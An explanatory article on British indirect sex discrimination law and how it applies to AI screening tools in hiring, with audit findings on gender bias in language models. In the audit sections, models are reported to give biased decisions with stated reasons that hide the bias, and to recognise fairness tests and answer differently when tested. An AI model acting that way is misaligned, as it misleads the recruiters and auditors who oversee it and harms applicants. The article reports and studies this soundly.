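# Indirect sex discrimination and the proportionality defence applied to AI hiring and screening tools

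## The legal test and how screening software selects applicants

In British law, indirect discrimination is the use of a rule that applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage, where the person applying the rule cannot justify it. A minimum height for recruits is the usual example, because more women than men fall short of it. The *Equality Act 2010* sets out this law and protects nine characteristics, including sex. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, a defence lawyers call objective justification.

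Many employers now use software to do the first sift of job applications. These screening tools score, rank, filter or summarise applicants before a human decides, or in place of a human decision. Atkinson (2020), in *Automated management, digital discrimination, and the Equality Act 2010*, described recruitment as employers' most common use of automated decision-making. A score from such a tool can exclude an applicant just as a height limit can. But somebody chose the height limit, whereas a statistical model produces the score, and the employer may know little about what determines it.

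### The four elements of section 19

Section 19 of the Act contains the definition. An employer discriminates against an applicant by applying to her a discriminatory "provision, criterion or practice", which lawyers shorten to PCP. The phrase is the statute's name for the neutral rule, test or way of working that she challenges. In a sex discrimination claim by a woman, a PCP is discriminatory if:

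- (a) the employer applies it, or would apply it, to men as well;
- (b) it puts, or would put, women at a "particular disadvantage" compared with men;
- (c) it puts, or would put, the claimant herself at that disadvantage; and
- (d) the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The section protects men in the same way. A claim fails if any of the four elements is missing.

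Element (a) makes the rule neutral. An employer who set a test only for women would be treating them differently, which is a separate wrong.

For element (b), a tribunal compares the effect of the PCP on women and on men within a group called the pool for comparison. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's judgment in *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), a claim by Home Office staff over a promotion test that minority ethnic candidates and older candidates failed more often than others. Nobody knew why, and Lady Hale, with whom the other four justices agreed, held that the claimants did not have to explain it. She gave the example of an employer who demanded a high chess grade, which would put women at a disadvantage even though there is no accepted explanation for their lower average grades. A PCP also does not have to disadvantage every woman. A minimum height requirement can be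 indirectly discriminatory even though some women are taller than most men.

Element (c) requires the claimant herself to have suffered the same disadvantage as the group because of the PCP. Lady Hale accepted that an employer may defend a claim by showing that the individual failed for another reason, such as not preparing for the test or not turning up. The words "would put" widen both (b) and (c). According to the government's *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*, indirect discrimination can also occur where a policy would put a person at a disadvantage if it were applied.

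Element (d) is the defence, which the employer has to prove. Lady Hale remarked that some judges had been reluctant to reach this stage but had no reason to be. An employer who has to justify a rule has not yet done anything unlawful, and may have a very good reason for the rule. She gave the example of fitness standards for firefighters and police officers.

Since 1 January 2024, section 19A has extended the protection to people outside the disadvantaged group who suffer "substantively the same disadvantage" as its members. Suppose a tool marks down gaps in employment and this puts women at a particular disadvantage. A man whom the tool rejects because he took three years out to look after a parent may also have a claim, subject to the employer's defence.

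Section 13 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as rejecting a woman because she is a woman. The characteristic must be the reason for the treatment, but the claimant need not prove a hostile motive. In an indirect claim, the PCP must cause the disadvantage. The defences also differ. Section 13 allows an employer to justify direct discrimination on grounds of age but not sex, so an employer who has directly discriminated against a woman is liable unless one of a few narrow statutory exceptions applies. A rule can discriminate directly without mentioning sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords treated a rule based on state retirement age as direct discrimination because that age then differed for men and women and so corresponded exactly to sex.

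### Job applicants and the reach of the Act

Sections 13 and 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* only define discrimination; section 39 makes it unlawful in recruitment. Under section 39(1), an employer must not discriminate against a person in the arrangements for deciding to whom to offer employment, in the terms of an offer, or by not offering employment. The word "arrangements" matters most for screening tools because it covers steps taken before any decision about an offer. Software that rejects an applicant on the first day is part of how the employer decides who will get an offer. So is software that only summarises CVs for a recruiter, if the summaries affect who goes further.

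The employment provisions of the *Equality Act 2010* extend to England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has had separate legislation from the start. The first British statute on sex discrimination was the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, and a separate Sex Discrimination (Northern Ireland) Order followed in 1976, according to the University of Edinburgh's history of the Act. "British law" therefore means the law of Great Britain, not Northern Ireland.

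### Where the doctrine came from

Britain took the idea of indirect discrimination from the United States, where it came from a case about a hiring test. The US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971) concerned a power station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began requiring new recruits to every department except Labor to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of those graduates would have failed.

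These requirements applied to everyone but affected Black and white candidates differently. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

The Court of Appeals had upheld the requirements because it found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court reversed that part of its judgment. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the statute covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that the standard was business necessity. Duke Power could not meet it. The company had made no meaningful study of whether the diploma or the tests were related to performance. A vice president testified that the company had thought they would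 improve the general quality of the workforce. Employees without the diploma or the tests had continued to do the jobs satisfactorily. Burger concluded that any test had to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Apart from the statistical model, the case had all the elements of a modern dispute about screening software, namely a score, a cut-off and an employer's belief that the score was related to the work.

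Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, brought the idea of indirect discrimination into British law. In a written answer on 6 February 1975, he said he was considering what lessons to draw from his recent examination of practice in the United States (Hansard, 1975). Seven weeks later, opening the Commons debate on the Sex Discrimination Bill, he said ministers had come to think the Bill would be too narrow if it dealt only with direct and intentional discrimination (Hansard, 1975). He gave the example of a minimum height that the job did not need, which would be unlawful whether or not the employer meant to exclude women. *The Origins of the Race Relations Act* (Sooben, 1990), which drew on help from Jenkins, attributes the presence of indirect discrimination in British statutes largely to the American example. The Sex Discrimination Act 1975 then became the model for the Race Relations Act 1976.

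The 1975 wording was narrower than today's. A woman had to show that the employer had applied a "requirement or condition" to her, that the proportion of women who could comply with it was "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men, and that it was to her detriment because she could not comply. A height limit fits this wording easily, but a factor that lowers an applicant's score without ruling her out fits it poorly.

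European Union law loosened the definition in two steps, which Lady Hale traced in *Essop*. A 1997 directive on the burden of proof in sex discrimination cases replaced "requirement or condition" with "provision, criterion or practice" (PCP), but still required the PCP to disadvantage a substantially higher proportion of one sex. The Race Directive of 2000 dropped the reference to proportions and required that the PCP "would put" a group at a particular disadvantage. A 2006 directive used the same wording for women and men in employment. British law adopted the new wording first for the fields that EU law covered, and in 2010 for every field within the Equality Act. Lady Hale thought it "inconceivable" that the later versions were meant to give less protection than the earlier ones. Section 19 of the Act, which contains the 2010 wording, was still unchanged in April 2026, after the UK had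 left the EU.

### The government's position on algorithms

Sections 19 and 39 of the Equality Act do not mention software. In March 2018, during the committee stage of the Data Protection Bill, opposition MPs proposed new clauses on automated decisions at work. Hansard's *Data Protection Bill (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2018) records Home Office minister Victoria Atkins replying that the government opposed the clauses because the Equality Act already protected workers against direct and indirect discrimination "by computer or algorithm-based decisions". She said an employer was liable for the outcome of its actions whether those actions came from a manager or from a "computer, algorithm or mechanical process". If an algorithm rejected applicants because their names suggested a particular ethnicity, she said, the employer would be liable for race discrimination, regardless of who had designed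 the algorithm or for what purpose.

Liam Byrne, who had moved the amendment, called this Panglossian. He objected less to her reading of the Act than to the idea that the Act was working, and he wanted more facts about what was happening in the labour market. He withdrew the amendment. Ministers later repeated her position in a written answer, available on Parallel Parliament, that expressly covers job applicants and artificial intelligence.

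A tribunal must apply the words of the Act and is not bound by a minister's view in committee, but academic lawyers have mostly read the Act the same way as the minister. Atkinson concluded that existing law could to a large extent capture discrimination by algorithm, but noted that in 2020 there was no case law directly on the point. In *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, Kelly-Lyth (2023) found the European rules from which much of the British Act derives "remarkably robust", and argued that most of the gaps in them are older than the technology. The debate is therefore more about how a tribunal would apply each element of the test to a screening tool than about whether the Act applies.

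### How a model turns applications into a shortlist

Some screening tools follow rules that a person wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence. These raise few new problems. In machine learning, the developer instead supplies past examples, and a training procedure derives the rule from patterns in them.

The developer first chooses features, the pieces of information the model will use about each applicant, such as years of experience, degree subject, a test result, or whether a certain word appears in the CV. Each feature is converted to a number, so each applicant is represented by a list of numbers, written x. The developer then chooses the target variable, y, which is the outcome the model will predict. Employers want to predict who will be good at the job, but they have no direct record of this. The developer therefore uses something the employer has recorded, such as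 whether managers hired a past applicant, what rating she later received, or whether she was still there after a year. A model that predicts past hiring decisions will reproduce the preferences of the people who made them.

The training data are past cases for which both x and y are known. A simple model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and uses a formula to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until these numbers match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. If past recruits with a certain qualification mostly earned good ratings and those with a gap in their employment mostly did not, the qualification ends up with a positive weight and the gap with a negative one. Nobody has to decide that gaps matter or explain why they would. Larger models combine features in more complicated ways, and their weights are much harder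 to interpret, but developers fit them on the same principle.

The model gives each new applicant a score. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) write this score as p̂(y | x), the estimated probability of outcome y for a person with features x. The hat over the p marks it as an estimate of the true probability, which nobody knows. The estimate can be wrong because the training sample was small, the recorded outcomes contain errors, important information is missing, or the model has the wrong form. If an employer has hired few women, the estimates for women may rest on very little evidence.

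A score does not select anyone until somebody sets a cut-off. In the decision theory that Sargeant and Magnusson use, the right cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Say that interviewing a suitable applicant is worth b to the employer and interviewing an unsuitable one costs c. An applicant whose probability of being suitable is p is then worth interviewing if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c).

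If a suitable candidate is worth four times what a wasted interview costs, the cut-off is 1/5, and everyone with a score above 0.2 goes through. An employer may instead have a fixed number of interview places, so the cut-off falls where the places run out. Either way, the cut-off is a human choice separate from the model, and moving it changes who gets through without changing any scores.

An applicant's sex can affect the result even when it is not one of the model's features, because other features can carry information about it. These features are called proxies, and several weak proxies together can amount to a strong one. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a "suitability score" that a developer has trained on previously successful applications. In this example, the features associated with success include speaking slowly, using active verbs and playing certain sports. If women applicants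 on average speak faster, write more tentatively and play other sports, they will score lower, even though the employer never gave the model anyone's sex. Atkinson makes a similar point about promotion, where a model trained on the records of a senior management team made up mostly of white men is likely to favour white men.

### Language models that process CVs

Some tools score applicants with a language model. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and then trains it further to follow instructions. An employer or a vendor (the company that supplies the tool) gives the model the job description, a CV and an instruction, such as to mark the applicant out of ten or to write a short summary for the recruiter, and the model answers in text. Other tools use a language model only to convert each CV and the job description into lists of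 numbers, and then rank applicants by how close their CV's list is to the job description's.

Using a general-purpose language model to score applicants changes several of the facts a legal argument would depend on. A developer who builds a model from an employer's own records chooses a target variable, and the employer can at least check the scores against what happened to past recruits. Nobody has chosen a target variable for the job when an employer asks a general-purpose model for a mark out of ten. A mark of seven is not the probability of any particular outcome, and the employer will not know whether it predicts good work until somebody compares the marks with later results.

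The source of any bias also differs. In a model built on the employer's records, bias comes largely from that employer's history. A language model learns associations between women, men and kinds of work from text written by millions of people outside the firm, so an employer with an even-handed record can still buy a biased tool. A language model also has no fixed list of features to inspect. The text it processes can include a first name, membership of a women's football club and the phrasing of a covering letter, unless somebody removes them. An applicant's score may also change when the recruiter rewords the instruction, and sometimes when the tool scores the same CV twice.

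Vendors can combine the two approaches. One vendor may further train a language model on a client's past hiring decisions, so that the system again has a target variable and learns from the client's history. Another may use the language model only to extract qualifications and dates from CVs, and leave the scoring to a conventional model. An employer who knows only that the product "uses AI" cannot tell which of these it has bought.

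### An invented example

The following figures are invented to illustrate the elements of section 19. An employer receives job applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men. A screening tool scores every application against the same cut-off. It puts 130 women and 200 men through to the next stage and rejects the other 870 women and 800 men.

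## What audits have found about sex bias in screening tools

In the invented example, the tool put through 13% of the women and 20% of the men. Outsiders rarely have such figures for a real tool, so most of the published evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give CVs to a language model, change the candidate's apparent sex, and compare the results. In the best-known older case, Amazon abandoned an experimental CV tool after its own checks revealed bias against women. Most of the language models tested in 2025 and 2026 slightly favoured women. Some favoured men, and the result can depend on the job and on how the researcher words the task.

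### The name-swap method

Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

To audit a language model, a researcher puts a woman's name on one copy of a CV and a man's name on another, then submits both with the same job details and instruction. A human recruiter would notice receiving the same CV twice, but the researcher can clear the model's memory between the two. Because the copies are otherwise identical, the name must be the reason if the model consistently scores them differently.

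Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 13 models. They took about 6,000 entry-level job postings from large American employers and built pairs of candidates with the same education and work history, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get a first telephone interview. In most pairs both candidates got the same answer, and those pairs cannot reveal a preference. If only the man got a yes in b pairs, only the woman got one in c pairs, and there were n pairs in all, then

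gap = (b − c) / n.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, b was 1,750, c was 827 and n was 48,048, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men.

### Results for recent models

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model in that audit that significantly favoured men. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points, and two showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues found the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and the next largest, 2.12 points, in DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, was one of the two without a significant gap. The 0.18-point gap, for Google's Gemma 4, is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

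A name can matter more when a model has to choose between two candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked them to choose a candidate. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 valid answers, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. An unbiased model would have chosen her half the time, because each CV appeared once under each name. All 22 models significantly favoured women. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's sex, the women's share rose to 58.9%. When he replaced the names with neutral labels and varied which label stood for which sex, the women's share returned to half.

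Rozado also had the models score the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women still scored higher on average, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model's gap was statistically significant. Perhaps the name matters mainly when the model would otherwise rate two candidates about equally. If so, names might have almost no effect when an employer scores thousands of applications separately, but a clear effect when it uses the same model to choose between two finalists.

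Even a small difference in scores can move people across a cut-off. Jiafu An and three co-authors randomly assigned names, qualifications and experience to about 361,000 fictitious CVs and had five models score them out of 100. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that all five models gave women higher scores than men. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the difference was about 0.45 points. If an employer put through everyone who scored at least 80, which is about 35% of applicants, a Black woman's chance of getting through would be 1.7 percentage points higher than a white man's, and a white woman's would be 1.4 points higher. A Black man's chance would be 1.4 points lower, which a comparison of all women with all men would not reveal.

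The text that accompanies a CV can also affect the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several commercial and open models on the CVs of IT workers, always with an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the task, the gaps were close to zero. Interview rates differed by up to 12% when they added the employer's name, the location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and in some runs told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap that emerged favoured women over men and Black over white candidates, although the gaps by sex were generally smaller than those by race. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from the company text.

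The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. In one pair, the model accepted a CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker. It rejected Baker's for its dated format and mainly military background, but had treated both as minor concerns in Williams's case. A recruiter who looks for bias in a tool's stated reasons may therefore find none.

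Two further audits also found bias in favour of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used a Japanese setting, found that women scored higher overall across five models. The effect was largest for GPT-4o and was not statistically significant for Llama 3.3. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, averaged across models. This is a relative figure, so it cannot be compared directly with the percentage-point gaps that Gao and colleagues report.

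### When the result favours men

*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) reports a very different result for smaller open models. The researchers took 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked each model whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", describing the two as equally qualified. The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma, and most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Because the models saw only the advertisement and the two titles, with no CVs, the experiment measures their stereotypes about jobs more than their assessment of applicants.

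Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for exactly half the jobs. Most models still chose women for the lower-paid jobs, and the difference in advertised pay ranged from about 9% for Llama 3.1 to more than 50% for Ministral. Llama 3 chose women for better-paid jobs. Equal numbers overall can hide a disadvantage in particular jobs, which matters to a claimant who applied for only one of them.

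Other experiments found that bias varies with the job. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) built over 14,000 CVs typical of the Mexican labour market and switched the name and stated sex on each. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when switched to a man's name and sex, and men's CVs for nursing or primary teaching scored higher when switched to a woman's. The models Rozado tested favoured women in every profession, though not significantly for carpenters, and favoured them more strongly in professions that already employ more women. An and his co-authors, by contrast, found an advantage for women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

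Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, also found a disadvantage for women, in a different kind of system. This earlier audit, widely quoted by newspapers and trade sites, tested three embedding models, which rank CVs by their numerical closeness to a job description. It used about 550 real CVs, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. The models favoured women's names in only 11% of comparisons. The other 89% included comparisons with no significant difference as well as those that favoured men's names. Embedding models do not produce written answers, so an audit of a chatbot is poor evidence about them.

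The preference for women in many of the newer models may come from the later stage of training, in which developers try to correct biases that a model has learned from its text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggested this in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, which also found a slight preference for women. Gao and colleagues favour a similar explanation, since the only 2023 model they tested preferred men and almost all the later ones did not. This is plausible, but none of these researchers observed the training itself. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are also hard to explain by a model's generation alone, because Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men, while An and his co-authors found that it favoured women. The two teams used different CVs and asked for different outputs (a yes or no in one case, a score in the other), and may have used different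 versions of the model.

A man or a woman could therefore bring a claim about a screening tool. The direction of bias for one model, job and instruction is a poor guide to the direction for another, so a claimant would need evidence about the tool the employer used.

### What a name swap leaves out

A name-swap audit changes only the name on a CV and measures the effect on the tool's decision. If a tool rejects a man but would have accepted the same CV from a woman, that looks more like direct than indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination usually works through something else in the application, such as a career break, which the audit holds constant and so does not measure.

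If a tool deducts a mark for every year a candidate has spent out of work, a researcher who puts a woman's name and a man's name on the same CV will get the same score twice and report no bias. But if the women who apply have spent more years out of work than the men, they will score lower on average and fewer of them will get through. The same applies to a tool that counts part-time experience at half its value. A tool could even favour women's names and still put women at a disadvantage overall, if the penalty for career breaks outweighed the benefit of the name.

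*PopResume* (2026) sets out a method that divides the effect of sex or race on a CV's score into one part that runs through education and work experience and another that runs through names and addresses. The method treats the first part as legally permissible because those qualifications are relevant to the job. Under section 19 of Britain's Equality Act, however, an employer must still justify a tool's use of work experience if it puts women at a particular disadvantage.

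*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) describes an earlier test of ChatGPT as a CV screener that found no bias by sex or race but found discrimination by pregnancy status. Swapping names on a CV that doesn't mention pregnancy could not have detected this discrimination.

There is less evidence about career gaps themselves. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on whether candidates with employment gaps perform as well as other candidates, and all ten leaned towards saying that they do. The test measured only stated opinions on a general question. Karvonen and Marks found that models which gave neutral reasons still made biased decisions, so an employer should not assume that a model which gives a favourable answer about career gaps will ignore a gap when it scores a CV.

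Removing names does not remove every sign of sex either. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (2025) explains that recruiters may infer an applicant's sex from the wording of a CV. Earlier research found that women who used less feminine language in covering letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. Neutral labels eliminated the gap in Rozado's experiment, but he used CVs written by language models that were told to omit any clue to sex, and CVs written by real applicants may contain such clues.

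### The Information Commissioner's audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools, with their consent. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) covers tools that search for candidates, score CVs and predict who will succeed in the selection process. The audits excluded generative AI, so they provide little evidence about the kind of language model in the experiments above. They examined how vendors handled data and tested for bias, but did not set out to measure how many women and men each tool put through.

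Most vendors had considered bias. Many used the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. They could generally show what they had done when a tool failed, such as giving less weight to the feature responsible. Others relied on removing demographic information and proxies from the data. One vendor had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and was content that it was "at least better than random". The ICO said this would usually not be enough for a tool that makes decisions without human intervention.

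Several vendors did not know the sex of the candidates in their data, so they predicted it, often from the first name. The ICO found that they generally could not show that these predictions were accurate enough for monitoring bias. Errors can make the gap between women's and men's selection rates look smaller than it is. In the invented example, suppose the software mislabels 10% of the women as men and 10% of the men as women, regardless of their scores. The group labelled "women" now contains 900 women, of whom 117 get through, and 100 men, of whom 20 do. Its selection rate is 13.7% instead of 13%. The rate for the group labelled "men" falls from 20% to 19.3%, so the measured gap shrinks from 7 percentage points to 5.6. More errors would shrink it further, and a tool that would fail a bias test with accurate labels could pass it. The ICO suggested asking candidates directly, in an optional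 survey after the recruitment process.

One vendor let recruiters filter people in or out of the list of suggested candidates by predicted sex and ethnicity. Its tool searched a large database of profiles, many of them from job networking sites, and inferred both characteristics from each person's name and other details. The vendor itself had not tested the tool for bias, and an outside firm had tested it only on artificial data. The ICO considered the filtering unlikely to be fair. It made 296 recommendations across all the audits, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part.

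In March 2026 the ICO followed this up with *Recruitment rewired*, a report based on what over 30 employers said about their use of automation in recruitment. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them. The ICO concluded that many were probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and that employers should expand their monitoring for bias. Automation was most common in the early filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. A biased score can exclude the most people at this stage, before a recruiter has seen them.

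### From the laboratory to employers' tools

The experiments mostly test general-purpose models with instructions the researchers wrote, whereas a vendor may write its own, remove names or train the model further. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, argue that tests of open models can still approximate the behaviour of proprietary tools. Such tests are a reasonable warning that a product might be biased, but they are much weaker evidence of how biased a particular product is, because Karvonen and Marks could change the results substantially by adding a page of company information.

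The tasks tested may also differ from those employers use the models for. Most of the experiments ask a model to score candidates or choose between them. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) draws on interviews with several companies that use language models in hiring, and tests how models retrieve CVs that match a job advertisement and summarise them for a recruiter. If a summary leaves out a woman's management experience, she could miss out on an interview, and there would be no score to audit. The models also go out of date quickly. The 22 models Rozado tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced, although an employer may still have a product that runs on an older model.

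Another problem with obvious tests is that recent models recognise them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for decisions on hiring, lending and medical priority. Their main comparison was by race, and they found no difference that survived statistical correction. When they asked a model to rank the same profile under several names, it returned a tie every time. When they asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models' answers described a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The models also returned a tie every time when the profiles differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference. But a vendor who runs only this kind of test will get a clean result whether or not the tool is biased in normal use. When Vohra and Ravikiran varied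 the quality of the profiles to disguise the test, the models no longer returned ties, and their responses mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time.

Candidate order affected the rankings at least as much as any racial difference did. Rozado found a much larger effect of order, with the first-listed candidate chosen 63.5% of the time. This is unfair to whoever is listed second, but it disadvantages one sex only if the order is related to sex.

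Experiments on the model alone also leave out the recruiter who sees its output. At the University of Washington, 528 people selected job candidates with the help of simulated AI systems that had different levels of racial bias. The participants showed little bias when they chose without recommendations, but mirrored the system's bias when they received them. The candidates were all men, so the experiment did not test for sex bias.

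## Identifying the provision, criterion or practice when a model does the selecting

A claimant who wants to challenge a screening tool must first name the PCP. If an employer sets a minimum height, the height requirement is the obvious PCP. With a screening tool, she could name the tool itself, something inside it, or the recruitment process around it. Her choice affects which figures the tribunal compares and what the employer has to justify.

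### How broadly courts read the term

The Equality Act does not define "provision, criterion or practice" (PCP), and courts read the phrase broadly. In *British Airways plc v Starmer* (2005), a pilot asked to halve her hours, but the airline offered only 75% of full time. It argued that this was a single discretionary decision about one employee, not a PCP. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed. It held that the three words are alternatives, so a claimant needs only one, and that a practice or criterion can allow exceptions. It did not matter whether the airline had applied the 75% minimum to anyone else, because a tribunal can ask what would happen if it did. A claimant challenging an unusual PCP may lack statistics, which makes the disadvantage harder to prove but does not stop the condition being a PCP.

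The claimant chooses the PCP. In *Starmer*, the appeal tribunal quoted *Allonby v Accrington College* (2001), where the Court of Appeal held that if a claimant can realistically identify a requirement that supports her case, it does not matter that the employer can find a different, unobjectionable one in the same facts. An employer therefore cannot defeat a claim about its screening tool by replying that it required only a strong application.

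Small differences in how a PCP is worded can decide a case. In *Allen v Primark Stores Ltd* (2022), a department manager complained that Primark required her to guarantee she would be available for Thursday late shifts. The employment tribunal compared her with a group that included two male managers who also had childcare responsibilities and sometimes worked that shift when asked, and it found that women were at no disadvantage. The Employment Appeal Tribunal set the decision aside because the men did not have to guarantee their availability, so the tribunal had tested a different PCP from the one she had named.

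Although the claimant chooses the PCP, the tribunal decides on the pool for comparison, which will generally be everyone the PCP affects. She cannot define the PCP to cover only the people who happened to do worst. In *The Royal Parks Ltd v E Antwi and Others* (2023), the claimants compared the charity's own employees with workers on its toilets and cleaning contract, leaving out all its other outsourced workers. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal had defined the PCP wrongly and so adopted an "indefensible" pool.

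The Court of Appeal set a further limit in *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), holding that a one-off decision can be a practice but is not necessarily one. A disabled employee alleged that his employer had a practice of requiring him to return to work without a proper investigation of his grievances. *Disability Discrimination* (Goudie, 2020) quotes the main passages of the judgment. Lady Justice Simler pointed out that Parliament had not used the words "act" or "decision". She said that "provision", "criterion" and "practice" all suggest a "state of affairs", meaning how the employer generally treats similar cases or would treat one if it came up again. *Fox v British Airways Plc* (2015) had described a practice as having something of "the element of repetition" about it. The claim in *Ishola* concerned adjustments for disability, but Simler held that the phrase "provision, criterion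 or practice" has the same meaning in indirect discrimination.

The two cases are compatible. British Airways set a condition that it could have applied to any pilot who asked for the same hours, whereas Transport for London's failure to investigate one man's grievance did not show how it would treat the next grievance.

A tool that scores every applicant by the same procedure falls well within this limit. Kelly-Lyth argues that the use of an algorithm "can easily be understood" as a PCP, and draws analogies with *Starmer* and *Government Legal Service v Brookes*, a case about a recruitment test. Atkinson thinks that an employer's use of automated decision-making would "undoubtedly" be a practice.

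Krupiy (2024), in *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010*, is more sceptical. She argues that the Act assumes a direct, one-way relationship between a person's protected characteristic, their group and their treatment, and that this assumption often fails for AI systems because they rely on correlations. One of her concerns is that a model may penalise people for attributes that resemble a protected characteristic but have no link to one. This gap is serious for people whom the Act does not recognise as a group, but it matters less to a woman alleging sex discrimination and does not rule out treating use of the tool as a PCP.

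### Five ways to describe the same rejection

In the invented example, the tool puts through 130 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men. Suppose that it marks applications out of 100 with a cut-off of 70, and that the employer then offers jobs to 26 women and 28 men. The table adds further invented figures to show how the claim changes with the PCP.

| PCP | Comparison | What the employer must justify |
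|---|---|---|
| Using the tool to select applicants | 13% of women and 20% of men get through | Selecting people with this tool |
| Deducting points for career gaps | 30% of women and 10% of men lose points | Counting gaps against applicants |
| Requiring a score of at least 70 | 13% of women and 20% of men reach 70; 30% and 38% reach 60 | Setting the cut-off at 70 |
| A setting, chosen by the employer, that doubles the weight of recent experience | 13% of women and 20% of men get through with it on; 17% and 21% with it off | Doubling the weight |
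| The whole recruitment process | 2.6% of women and 2.8% of men receive an offer | The process as a whole |

The claimant has the least to prove if she identifies the tool itself as the PCP. Under *Essop*, she needs to show the difference between women's and men's results but not the reason for it, and in general any woman the tool rejected can rely on this PCP.

The deduction for career gaps is a narrower practice to challenge, and the employer would have to explain what gaps have to do with the job. But only a woman with a gap can rely on it, and she has to find out that the deduction exists. There may be no fixed deduction, because in a language model or another complicated model the effect of a gap can depend on the rest of the application. For these systems, it will often be safer to name the tool itself as the provision, criterion or practice.

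Treating the cut-off score, rather than the tool, as the provision, criterion or practice leaves the pass rates the same but changes what the employer must justify. An employer might have good evidence that higher scorers do better work and still have no reason for choosing a cut-off of 70 over 60. The cut-off is closest to a traditional case because someone at the employer chose it and can be asked why.

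For a woman the tool rejected, the whole hiring process is the worst choice of PCP. Among candidates who reached the interview, 20% of women received offers, compared with 14% of men, so the figures for the whole process show little of the tool's effect. Under *Allonby*, the employer cannot make her use those figures if the tool is a realistic PCP.

A broad PCP is more useful when a claimant cannot tell which stage disadvantaged her, or when her complaint is that nobody was checking. *Starmer* describes a 1983 case, *Watches of Switzerland Ltd v Savell*, in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that having to go through a promotion procedure without adequate mechanisms to prevent subconscious bias was a requirement. An applicant could adapt this to a recruitment process that uses a screening tool without testing its effect on women. Simler said in *Ishola* that the state of affairs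 a PCP describes can be framed negatively. An employer's inaction has also led to liability outside recruitment. According to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Employment tribunal and court judgments* (2026), the appeal tribunal upheld a finding of indirect race discrimination against Great Ormond Street Hospital, which had failed for over a year to improve the terms of staff who had transferred to it.

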